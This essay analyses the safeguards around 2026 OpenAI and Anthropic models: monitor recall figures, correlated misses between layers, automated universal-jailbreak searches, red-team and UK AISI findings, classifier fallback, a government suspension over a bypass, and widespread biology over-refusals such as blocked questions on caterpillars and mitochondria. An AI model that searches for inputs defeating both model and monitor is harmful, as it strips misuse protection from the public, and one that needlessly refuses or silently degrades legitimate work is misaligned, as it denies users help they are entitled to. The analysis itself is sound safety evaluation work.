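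To simulate ordinary use, OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol rewrite the last reply, and used an automated grader to look for policy violations. Overall, Sol broke the rules about as often as GPT-5.5. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, while disallowed mental health replies fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. Ordinary users would probably not notice a difference, but the simulation is weak evidence of how Sol responds to people who keep rewording a request until it works.

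### Activation classifiers and wider blocking

GPT-5.6 kept OpenAI's two-tier monitor from 2025, a fast topical classifier followed by a reasoning model. For Sol and Terra, OpenAI added activation classifiers.

If the model's activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the reply on the user's screen while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. The system then blocks the reply if it is harmful and resumes it if not. A false alarm at the first step therefore usually causes only a short wait. OpenAI applies this system only to higher-risk uses.

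A conversation goes to the reasoning model for closer inspection if either an activation classifier or the older topical classifier flags it. For Luna, only the topical classifier can trigger this inspection.

The monitor also enforces a stricter rule than the one OpenAI trains into the model. It blocks some dual-use help that could make risky laboratory work easier, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus. In cybersecurity, it blocks large-scale vulnerability searches by AI agents and attacks that chain several vulnerabilities together. Trusted access programs relax some of these blocks for verified users, and GPT-5.6-Cyber is part of the same effort.

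OpenAI has given the monitor some decisions about dual-use requests that the model doesn't make at all, which affects how to read the model's dual-use scores. A better model would leave the monitor fewer mistakes to catch, but it wouldn't take over these decisions. This arrangement makes it easier to set different limits for different customers, but by design it leaves the public dependent on the classifier layer for protection against misuse through those requests.

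OpenAI says that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. The increase probably reflects a combination of better detection, a stricter rule, and more false alarms. OpenAI admits that the blocks can get in the way of harmless users. In ChatGPT and Codex, it offers them a button to retry the blocked request on a less capable model, which is a form of fallback.

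So either the model or an external classifier can now block a harmless request. Sol's 1.1% over-refusal rate in biology includes only the model's refusals. Someone doing legitimate security work might see fewer refusals from the model and still get blocked more often than before.

### How much the monitor catches

OpenAI tested the whole monitoring system on borderline and dangerous cases from real traffic, conversations from its investigations team, and synthetic examples. Experts in biology and cybersecurity checked the examples. The table shows the monitor's recall.

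| | Checking the prompt | Checking the reply | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The monitor missed 5.2% of the biology cases and 19.4% of the cybersecurity cases. Requests from attackers and defenders often look the same in security work, which probably explains much of the gap. OpenAI gave a precision figure in 2025 but not this time, so the table doesn't show how many of the monitor's flags were false alarms.

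The three columns also show roughly how much is gained by combining the two checks. The overall figure is higher than either of the others, so it presumably counts a case as caught if either check flags it. In biology, the prompt check missed 12.3% of cases and the reply check missed 10.3%. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 1.3% of cases, but they actually missed 5.2%. In cybersecurity, both would miss 5.1% if their misses were independent, but they actually missed 19.4%. The reply check alone missed 20.2%, so adding the prompt check caught less than one extra case in a hundred.

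By Alotaibi and Ahmed's formula, these figures correspond to a correlation of about 0.4 in biology and 0.8 in cybersecurity. Some overlap is natural because both checks are part of the same system and examine the same conversation. But the correlation in cybersecurity means that a second check on a hard case can add almost nothing, even when each check looks useful by itself.

### Does separate training decorrelate the layers?

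OpenAI writes that it trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers and offline safeguards "to decorrelate our safeguards". It does not make this claim in its account of cybersecurity training.

Training the monitor separately from the main model should help somewhat. If someone mislabels a batch of dangerous prompts as harmless and only the main model trains on it, the monitor won't learn the same error. A jailbreak that confuses the main model also may not work on a reasoning model that only compares replies with a list of dangerous categories.

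Separate training leaves several sources of shared error in place. Both layers are designed to enforce OpenAI's view of what is dangerous, so both could miss a threat that its experts overlooked. Some requests are also harder to judge than others, just as some inputs were harder for Knight and Leveson's independent programmers to handle correctly. And the activation classifiers read the main model's internal numbers. If they largely track its decision to refuse, as some of the probes in Mishra and colleagues' tests did, a jailbreak that makes the model treat a request as harmless might make its activations look harmless too. OpenAI partly guards against this by keeping the older topical classifier alongside the activation-based ones.

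The effect of correlation on Sol's biology protection could be large. Suppose the model misses 5.7% of severe requests and the monitor misses 5.2%. If the misses are independent, then:

joint miss rate = 0.057 × 0.052 ≈ 0.3%

If the two layers' misses overlap completely, the joint miss rate is 5.2%, which means about 17 times as many dangerous answers as if the misses were independent. Neither layer's own score would change. With a correlation of 0.4, similar to the one between the monitor's two biology checks, the joint miss rate would be about 2.3%.

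These numbers illustrate the range but don't estimate Sol's real failure rate, because OpenAI measured the 5.7% and the 5.2% on test sets with different mixtures of real, synthetic and adversarial examples. The "severe" requests in one may be easier or harder than the "high-risk" cases in the other.

OpenAI could test the decorrelation claim directly by running the monitor on the severe requests that Sol answered unsafely and publishing the share it caught. Catching about 95% of them, as the monitor did on its own test set, would support the claim, while catching 50% would count against it. OpenAI did something similar in 2025 with its sample of successful GPT-5 jailbreaks, but the GPT-5.6 results include no such figure for biology.

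### Attacks on the whole GPT-5.6 stack

For cybersecurity, OpenAI did measure one attack against the model and the monitor together. It used computing power equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. It then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can each take hundreds of steps.

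| GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, with blocking off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, with the original safeguards | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, after OpenAI's fixes | 0% |

The second row shows that the jailbreak got past the model's own refusals and barely reduced its ability. By contrast, the attacks that Cunningham and colleagues tried on Claude Opus 4 made its answers much less accurate. With the model no longer refusing, the original classifiers stopped about seven in eight of the tasks that the attacker could otherwise have solved. The final 0% is less informative because OpenAI had already studied this jailbreak and changed its safeguards to stop it, which it could not do for a new one.

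Four private red-teaming organizations also spent more than a month attacking GPT-5.6, with access to the monitor's reasoning and live feedback from the classifiers. OpenAI says it mitigated everything they found before launch.

UK AISI had similar access, along with the exact wording of OpenAI's policies. It found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, with no apparent loss of hacking ability. The testers often needed only hours to develop a jailbreak. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the jailbreaks UK AISI reported, but UK AISI expects more testing to turn up similar ones.

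Criminals can't read the monitor's reasoning, so they would probably need longer. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the more optimistic calculations. OpenAI argues that a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each would soon give up. That is convincing for ordinary jailbreaks, but UK AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks that survive a long task, which remove the need for a new one at each exchange.

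UK AISI looked for inputs that would defeat the model and the monitor at once, and found some each time. The two layers' failures may overlap little on average across a fixed set of prompts, but an attacker can search for the inputs that defeat both. Training the layers separately may make such inputs rarer without making them hard enough to find.

In *GPT-5.6*, the commentator thezvi noted that Sol without its classifiers was about as robust to jailbreaks as GPT-5.5, and concluded that a determined person could still break it. The two were also similarly robust in OpenAI's own multi-turn test, in which an automated attacker adapts to the model's answers. OpenAI's improvements against determined attackers in July therefore came mainly from outside the model.

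### GPT-6 Astra and the return to the model layer

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the company's first model at the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A safeguard failure could therefore do more damage with Astra than with Sol, so a lower miss rate would not by itself mean lower risk.

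OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company had mainly strengthened the system around the model for GPT-5.6, then "invested further into the model layer" for Astra. On OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol, reducing the share of missed requests by almost four fifths.

That comparison probably overstates Astra's improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that attacker models, including one called GPT-Red that OpenAI trained to find weaknesses, wrote the fixed collection of jailbreak prompts to get past earlier GPT models. OpenAI says that low scores for GPT-5.5 and Sol are therefore to be expected. Sol's 59% doesn't mean that two in five jailbreaks work on it in general.

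OpenAI took half of the prompts in each fixed set from an attacker it had not used to produce training data, so Astra could not do well just by learning the habits of the attackers it had trained against. It also reran the multi-turn test with attackers quite different from those in training, and Astra improved on earlier models there too.

The multi-turn test better shows how the model handles a persistent attacker. OpenAI gives the attacker a number of attempts and counts the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe help every time. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the system card, points out that Astra's worst-case result is still far from 100%. The commentary concludes that a determined person will still be able to jailbreak the model, and that OpenAI relies on monitoring outside the model to catch them.

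If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. At Sol's 41%, the chance would be over 99%. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker would choose the most promising ones, but even a large improvement per attempt leaves many attacks for the monitor and account bans to stop.

### Stricter refusals for suspicious accounts

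OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more when the company considers a user or situation risky. In cybersecurity, this stricter setting rules out most dual-use requests that Astra would normally answer. In biology, it covers a wider set of dual-use prompts, and Astra handled 97.7% of prompts safely with the setting on.

This is a different way to reduce over-refusal. A model that treats everyone alike must either answer a borderline question for both a security engineer and a criminal or refuse them both. With two settings, OpenAI can keep the usual one fairly permissive and use the stricter one only for accounts that have already raised suspicion.

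It also makes the model layer depend on account monitoring. Someone with a new account gets the permissive setting until OpenAI notices a pattern, and someone who spreads requests over many accounts may never trigger the stricter setting and its extra refusals. OpenAI says it also gave its monitors more context for high-risk users, so they can catch misuse that isn't obvious from a single conversation.

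### Did Astra improve on both safety and over-refusal?

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra achieved a "Pareto improvement" over Sol in handling unsafe requests safely and avoiding unnecessary refusals, meaning it got better at one or both and worse at neither. OpenAI supports this with a chart of its general tests, which cover many kinds of harmful and legitimate requests.

The claim doesn't hold for biology.

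| Model alone | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe requests handled safely | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual-use requests handled safely | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Benign requests not over-refused | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

Astra's needless refusals doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. OpenAI acknowledges a slight regression next to the table in the system card but omits it from the shorter overview. Astra does better than GPT-5.5 in every row of the table.

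Most of the gain still seems to come from better discrimination between benign and severe requests. GPT-5.4 refused 30.4% of benign requests and still missed 3.9% of severe ones, so extreme caution alone had never brought OpenAI's models close to Astra's miss rate of 0.2%. Astra achieved that rate while refusing about 2.2% of benign requests. The small increase in over-refusal fits the Frontier Model Forum's warning that training against jailbreaks makes models more cautious in general.

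SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organization, found the same pattern when it tested both models, with their safeguards in place, on a set of questions called BioTIER. It counted a request as refused if the system blocked it or if the reply didn't really answer it.

| With safeguards on | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to refuse: refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Benign requests: allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

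Astra again refused many more of the requests it was supposed to refuse, but wrongly refused 4.7% of the benign ones, up from 1%. OpenAI's own figures don't show how often its monitor blocks harmless biology questions, but Sol's 99% is evidence that it blocked very few, at least in this test.

Whether the change is worth it depends on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose one in every 1,000 biology requests is harmful. At SecureBio's rates, out of a million requests, Astra would refuse 167 more harmful ones than Sol and about 37,000 more benign ones, or roughly 220 needless refusals for each extra harmful request refused. Many people would accept that tradeoff to prevent help with a pandemic pathogen, but they might not for less dangerous information. In practice there would probably be fewer needless refusals, because most biology questions are further from the borderline than the ones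 in a safety test.

SecureBio's results also show that the earlier calculation is a poor guide to actual failure rates. Multiplying OpenAI's figures for Sol gave a joint miss rate between 0.3% and 5.2%, yet Sol's complete stack failed to refuse 33.8% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should. Some of this gap must come from disagreement about what to refuse, since OpenAI's policy allows general answers to some sensitive questions. SecureBio also noted in its assessment of Sol that the answers it counted as failures varied widely in risk. The failure rate on severe requests may be far below 33.8%, but OpenAI would need to test the complete stack on those requests to show it.

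### What is left for the monitor to catch

Astra uses the same kind of monitor as Sol, including the activation classifiers, and OpenAI repeats that it trains the biology safeguards separately to make their misses less correlated. That correlation matters much less now because the model itself misses so few severe requests in OpenAI's test. The next table changes only the model and keeps the monitor's miss rate at the 5.2% that OpenAI measured for GPT-5.6. Like the earlier calculation, it combines different test sets and is only an illustration.

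| Per 100 severe biology requests | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model misses | 4.2 | 5.7 | 0.2 |
| Only the monitor stops it (independent misses) | 4.0 | 5.4 | 0.19 |
| Neither stops it (independent misses) | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Neither stops it (full overlap) | 4.2 | 5.2 | 0.2 |

In July, the number of requests that got past the model, leaving the monitor to catch them, rose by about a third, from 4.0 to 5.4 per 100. If the two layers failed independently, the share that got past both barely changed. With Astra, only 0.2 requests per 100 get past the model. Even if the monitor missed all of them, fewer would get through than with Sol under the favorable assumption of independence.

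The monitor has many more jailbreaks left to catch in cybersecurity. If it missed 19.4% of those that got past the model, about 8% of OpenAI's jailbreak prompts would get through Sol's whole stack, compared with 1.6% for Astra. If the monitor's misses overlapped completely with the model's, the figures would be 19.4% and 8.5%. These estimates are rougher still, because OpenAI chose the prompts for their success against earlier models and didn't measure the monitor on them.

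OpenAI's tests of the complete Astra stack gave better results than its July tests. Old cybersecurity jailbreaks, and systematic variations on them, produced no working exploits on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks. But when OpenAI searched for new techniques, it found jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and it then added mitigations. Four private red-teaming organizations found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, which require an attack to defeat the policy and leave the model able to do the work.

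## Anthropic in 2026: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one model and differ in safeguards

OpenAI responded to GPT-6 Astra's greater danger partly by strengthening the model's own refusals. Three months earlier, Anthropic had put most of its new protection into classifiers. On 9 June 2026 it released one model under two names. It put Claude Fable 5 on general sale with a broad set of classifiers, and offered Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners with some of those classifiers switched off. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), explains in a footnote that the safeguards distinguish the two models.

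Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, so a test of Mythos 5 with its safeguards off also measures how Fable 5's model behaves on its own. Anthropic published several such tests.

### What the classifiers block

The shared model belongs to a tier that Anthropic calls Mythos-class, above its Opus models. Anthropic released the first model in the tier, Claude Mythos Preview, only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of cyber defenders and maintainers of critical software. It limited the release because of the model's hacking ability, and Mythos 5 is even better at hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two new models reports that Mythos 5 wrote a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts on a set of Firefox flaws, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable model.

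Fable 5's new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competitor). In cybersecurity, they block dual-use work as well as obvious attacks. The classifiers follow the two-stage design of Anthropic's weapons classifiers, with a probe as the first stage. Anthropic weighted the training data towards long tasks by AI agents because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse.

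On ExploitBench, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 episodes of undisguised exploit development, a miss rate of 0.7%. But the flag came after an average of 27 turns, when the model had already done some of the work.

Anthropic previously used classifiers descended from its Constitutional Classifiers to block a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It kept those and added a much broader classifier that initially caught most requests about biology and chemistry. Anthropic said it did this because well-resourced groups might use the model for dangerous research and because models had become better at practical science.

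One exercise supports the second reason. Six teams used Mythos 5 to design a defense against an engineered crop disease. Each team paired biologists with experts in using language models. Two of the three teams of general biologists beat all three teams that included plant-disease specialists. Anthropic judged that the model still fell short of the company's threshold for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

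A fourth classifier covers work on frontier AI development, such as building training infrastructure for large models. At first it made answers worse without telling the user. According to ilsoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), critics objected that this hidden degradation hindered legitimate research and made it impossible to judge the model's real performance. By 11 June Anthropic had replaced it with a visible switch to an Opus model.

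### Why fallback makes wider blocking easier to justify

When one of these classifiers fires, a less capable model usually answers instead (Opus 4.8 at launch). This fallback is automatic in Anthropic's apps, where a notice names the model that answered. The API blocks the request by default and states the reason, but developers can turn fallback on.

Fallback makes a false alarm cheaper, because an honest user loses only the difference between two answers. It also makes a correct alarm less protective, because an attacker still gets whatever Opus 4.8 will provide. Let q be the chance that a request is harmful. Falling back is better than letting Fable answer if:

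q × (extra harm from Fable's answer) > (1 − q) × (extra benefit from Fable's answer)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest user gets 1 unit of benefit from Fable's answer and 0.8 from Opus's, while a harmful answer does 1,000 units of damage if it comes from Fable and 200 if it comes from Opus. If blocked requests were refused outright, blocking would be worthwhile when more than about one request in 1,000 was harmful. If Opus answers them instead, blocking is worthwhile when more than about one in 4,000 is harmful. A developer with a good fallback model can therefore justify blocking many more harmless requests.

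The argument depends on the fallback model being much less dangerous. The Firefox test shows that this holds for writing exploits, but it holds less well for finding flaws. On CyberGym, where models must reproduce known vulnerabilities from a description, Mythos 5 succeeded on 83.8% of tasks and Opus 4.8 on 78.1%.

Anthropic said at launch that fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also said it had tuned the classifiers conservatively, and acknowledged in Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) that they might block some benign requests at first.

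The 5% figure is an average over all users, most of whom had no reason to ask about viruses or exploits. If one session in 25 involved biology or security and every one of those triggered fallback, the average would be 4%, so the figure could be accurate even if a biologist found Fable almost unusable. It also doesn't separate mistaken blocks from correct ones.

### The model with its classifiers off

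Anthropic tested the models on harmful and harmless prompts covering 16 areas of its usage policy in seven languages. The table gives miss rates and over-refusal rates.

| | Harmful requests answered harmfully | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2.29% | 0.40% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2.54% | 0.35% |
| Mythos Preview | 4.14% | 0.01% |
| Mythos 5, classifiers off | 2.91% | 0.03% |
| Fable 5, classifiers on | 3.06% | 0.01% |
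| Fable 5 on claude.ai, with standing instructions | 1.49% | 0.49% |

(All rows except the last are for the API with no system prompt.)

Mythos 5 refused about one harmless request in 3,300, less than a tenth of Opus 4.8's rate. By this measure, Anthropic had almost eliminated over-refusal in the model itself. Mythos 5's miss rate was only slightly higher than Opus 4.8's.

Switching on the classifiers made no measurable difference to the miss rate, since the gap between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 is within the margin of error. Most of the 16 policy areas are probably outside what the classifiers cover. The standing instructions on claude.ai halved Fable's miss rate. Anthropic also used them to correct weaker responses about suicide and self-harm, and to stop the model from giving doses and drug combinations to people who asked for safety reasons. Developers who use Fable through the API don't get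 these corrections unless they write their own instructions.

Fable's classifiers could also be blocking many harmless biology questions despite its over-refusal rate of 0.01%. Anthropic ran the over-refusal test with fallback active, so a harmless question that the classifiers blocked and Opus then answered presumably counted as answered.

A test in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, gives the clearest sign that the model itself had become less strict about cybersecurity. The test has 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware, and 61 legitimate ones, such as testing a website for weaknesses. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 refused 90.25% of the malicious requests and helped with 99.64% of the legitimate ones. Opus 4.8 refused 95.24% and helped with 94.84%.

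The miss rate doubled, from 4.8% to 9.8%, while failures to help with legitimate work almost disappeared. Each change amounts to about three prompts out of 61, so the test is too small for precise conclusions. But because the two changes are about the same size, the result looks more like a shift in the refusal threshold than a better ability to tell malicious requests from legitimate ones. The model did not become more permissive in every test. When given malicious tasks on a simulated computer, Mythos 5 refused 85.7%, compared with 81.7% for Opus 4.8 and 93.8% for Mythos Preview.

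Anthropic ran these agent tests only on Mythos 5, reasoning that a test of Fable 5 would mix the classifiers' interventions with the model's own behavior. Mythos 5 accepted some malicious requests, and Anthropic didn't report how many of them Fable 5's classifiers would have caught. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how much protection the model and the classifiers each provide on this test.

### Attacks on the cybersecurity classifiers

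Anthropic's automated attacker comes closer to measuring that load. It is an AI agent that pushes a model to complete short hacking tasks, with up to 400 turns and the ability to go back when something blocks it. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, each with its normal safeguards, and 5% with Fable 5.

The comparison omits Mythos 5 with its safeguards off, so it can't show exactly how much of the drop came from the classifiers, though most of it probably did. The attacker also completed most of the tasks with Opus 4.6, which has no classifiers that block cyber requests, so refusals alone had not stopped the attacker.

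Human attackers had more trouble than they did with earlier Claude models, but they made progress:

| Testers | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two narrow ones, on simpler tasks |
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| UK AISI | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions, then some multi-step malicious work, but no reliable completion of long tasks |
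| Trajectory Labs | Five days to adapt an earlier attack | A working Firefox exploit; narrow jailbreaks on simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours | No success in creating ransomware |

Public bounty participants and most of the outside firms attacked a version of Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards, not Fable itself. The bounty participants also couldn't rewind a conversation after a block, and they had no API access, which ruled out highly automated attacks. UK AISI warned that its results came from a short testing window and shouldn't be compared with its tests of other models. It made slower progress here than against GPT-5.6, but given those limits, this doesn't show that Fable was harder to break.

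Anthropic had expected the classifiers to hold for several days against continuous attack by top experts, and the results fit that modest claim. When an attack gets through, Anthropic relies on finding the attacker afterwards. It began retaining all customer traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to look for attacks spread over many requests.

### The June suspension

Three days after the launch, the US government's intervention forced both models offline. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers on a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had used this method to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

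On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The directive cited national security but, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, gave no details. Anthropic understood the concern to be that someone had found a jailbreak. It said it had seen only a narrow technique, which had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. It argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so recalling a product over a narrow one would essentially halt new releases if the same standard applied across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able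 to block unsafe releases but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tested, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

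This is good evidence that the Amazon researchers' results gave an attacker nothing new, but weaker evidence that the technique is harmless. The same bypass might also work on harder tasks, where Haiku would fail and Fable would succeed. A government official could reasonably worry about that even after an unimpressive demonstration. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos-class models. It also says researchers from CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

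Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase.

The trade-off looks poor judged on this technique alone, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. Unless Opus's own safeguards intervene, the block withholds little. The new classifier would be worth more if it also stopped the technique on harder targets. Anthropic may also simply have needed it to get the model back on sale.

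On 26 June the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

### The safety margin

Anthropic used the episode to explain how it sets its classifiers. They are meant to block clearly harmful requests and ambiguous ones, such as a search for vulnerabilities that could serve attack or defense. Anthropic also sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

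Suppose ambiguous requests start at 60 on the earlier danger scale from 0 to 100. With a threshold of 40, the margin covers scores from 40 to 59. Lowering the threshold to 20 doubles the margin, so the classifier blocks harmless requests across twice the range of scores.

The first benefit is that the classifier still blocks a harmful request that it mistakenly scores at 45 instead of 70. The margin also protects against weak jailbreaks. If a trick lowers every request's score by 30 points, an ambiguous request at 60 drops to 30, which gets through a threshold of 40 but not a threshold of 20. With the wider margin, the trick unlocks only requests that were probably harmless anyway.

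Anthropic therefore distinguishes between minor jailbreaks, which reach only into the margin or slightly beyond it, narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behavior, and universal ones. It classified every reported Fable 5 jailbreak as minor. That classification fits its account of the Amazon report but is harder to reconcile with UK AISI's finding, three weeks earlier, that a jailbreak sometimes enabled several steps of malicious work.

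The distinction is useful because a count of successful jailbreaks means little if most of them unlock ordinary defensive work. But Anthropic decides where the margin ends and ambiguous behavior begins, and it has an incentive to judge jailbreaks harmless.

### A four-part scale for jailbreaks

A shared scale would make such judgments less dependent on the company whose model someone has broken. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The proposal scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

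| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools or weaker models can do the same | It could significantly speed up even experts |
| Breadth | It works for a narrow set of targets | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

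The first two measure what an attacker gains, and the others measure how soon the jailbreak could become a real problem. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. It also planned to have a team watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

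The June proposal doesn't explain how to combine the four scores. This matters for a jailbreak that would greatly help an expert but that only one research group knows about. Averaging them would make the jailbreak look moderate until somebody published it. The capability score also depends on what else is available, so the same jailbreak of the same model will score lower as weaker models improve.

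Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low for capability gain, but the government treated it as much more serious. A common scale could narrow this disagreement but not eliminate it, because the two sides might still disagree about what the technique would do on a harder target.

### Caterpillars, mitochondria and the August revision

The biology classifier drew more ridicule than the cybersecurity classifiers, which had caused the suspension. During launch week, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz reported that standard cancer terminology triggered it. After the model returned in July, users posted screenshots of it declining to explain how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, answer a question about mitochondria, or list ten unanswered questions in cancer research, according to NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly*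 (2026). Some threatened to cancel their subscriptions. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator thezvi called the range of biology questions that triggered fallback "sometimes comically" broad.

A separate classifier caused these over-refusals, not the model. Users saw a notice that attributed the flag to "Fable's safeguards" and warned that the safeguards were intentionally broad. In 2024, Claude over-refused because of what Anthropic had trained it to decline. By June 2026, the model alone refused almost no harmless requests in Anthropic's tests, but the classifier was blocking requests about school-level biology.

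That made the problem quicker to fix. On 7 August, less than nine weeks after launch, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier without releasing a new model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's testing across its products. Users could now ask Fable about lab results, symptoms and ordinary educational topics, and health workers could get more help with clinical questions.

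Requests that Anthropic considers dual-use, such as those about virology, toxicology and molecular design, still triggered fallback, now to the newer Claude Opus 5. Fable therefore remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic explained that harmful and beneficial work can look identical. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. The company pointed professionals to trusted access programs.

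To make the change, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. It then verified that the new version would "still generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research.

Neither the word "generally" nor the 85% reduction is enough to work out the new classifier's miss rate. Suppose the old classifier blocked 100,000 biology requests, 100 of them harmful, and the new one blocks only 15,000 of those requests. The 85,000 it lets through could include none of the harmful requests or all 100, and the reduction would be 85% either way.

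Anthropic says the revised classifier is better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones, and its diagram shows that the boundary also moved to let more requests through. The newly allowed requests were probably almost all harmless, since questions about blood tests are easy to tell from questions about enhancing a virus. The cases that matter are near the new boundary, where someone might disguise dangerous research as medicine or coursework. Testing the classifier on disguised requests before and after the revision would show whether they now get through more easily.

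### What a benchmark measures when two models answer

Fallback also complicated independent measurements of Fable's capabilities. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, placed Fable 5 at the top of its Intelligence Index, but *Behold Mythos!* notes that the entry was for Fable "with fallback to Claude Opus 4.8", so the score was for a combination of two models.

How much this matters depends on the test. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and the classifiers flag 10 of them. If Fable answers 90% of the unflagged questions correctly and Opus answers 70% of the flagged ones correctly, the combined score is 88. If the evaluator uses the API's default setting, the flagged questions get no answer and the score falls to 81. Mythos 5, which has the same weights, would score 90. All three scores are correct, but they measure different products, and a reader who sees only the name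 "Fable 5" may take any of them for the model's ability.

The problem is much larger on cybersecurity tests. Anthropic reported no separate cyber scores for Fable because its classifiers fired so consistently that the results would be nearly the same as Opus 4.8's. A low score on such a test is evidence that the safeguards work, but it is almost no help in judging the underlying model. Few outsiders could test that model directly because Anthropic had limited Mythos 5 to its partners.

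The same ambiguity affects refusal tests. An evaluator who counts only outright refusals records a fallback as a helpful answer, while one who counts every intervention records it as a block. Comparing Fable's over-refusal with that of another developer's model requires knowing which method the evaluator used.

### Looser classifiers in later releases

Anthropic released Opus 5 between Fable's return and the August revision. It applied Fable's safeguards to the new model, except that it let all users search source code for vulnerabilities. It still blocked searching compiled programs, which attackers do more often. Anthropic considered the exception acceptable because Opus 5 was far worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws. Finding vulnerabilities was also most of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable to do in June.

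Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. It also gave an 85% reduction for medical and biology questions, which probably describes the August revision again. Anthropic had commercial reasons to reduce interventions. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his customers wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

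The underlying model changed in the same direction. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. In longer conversations, it performed about as well as Mythos 5. The standing instructions on claude.ai again improved its handling of harmful requests.

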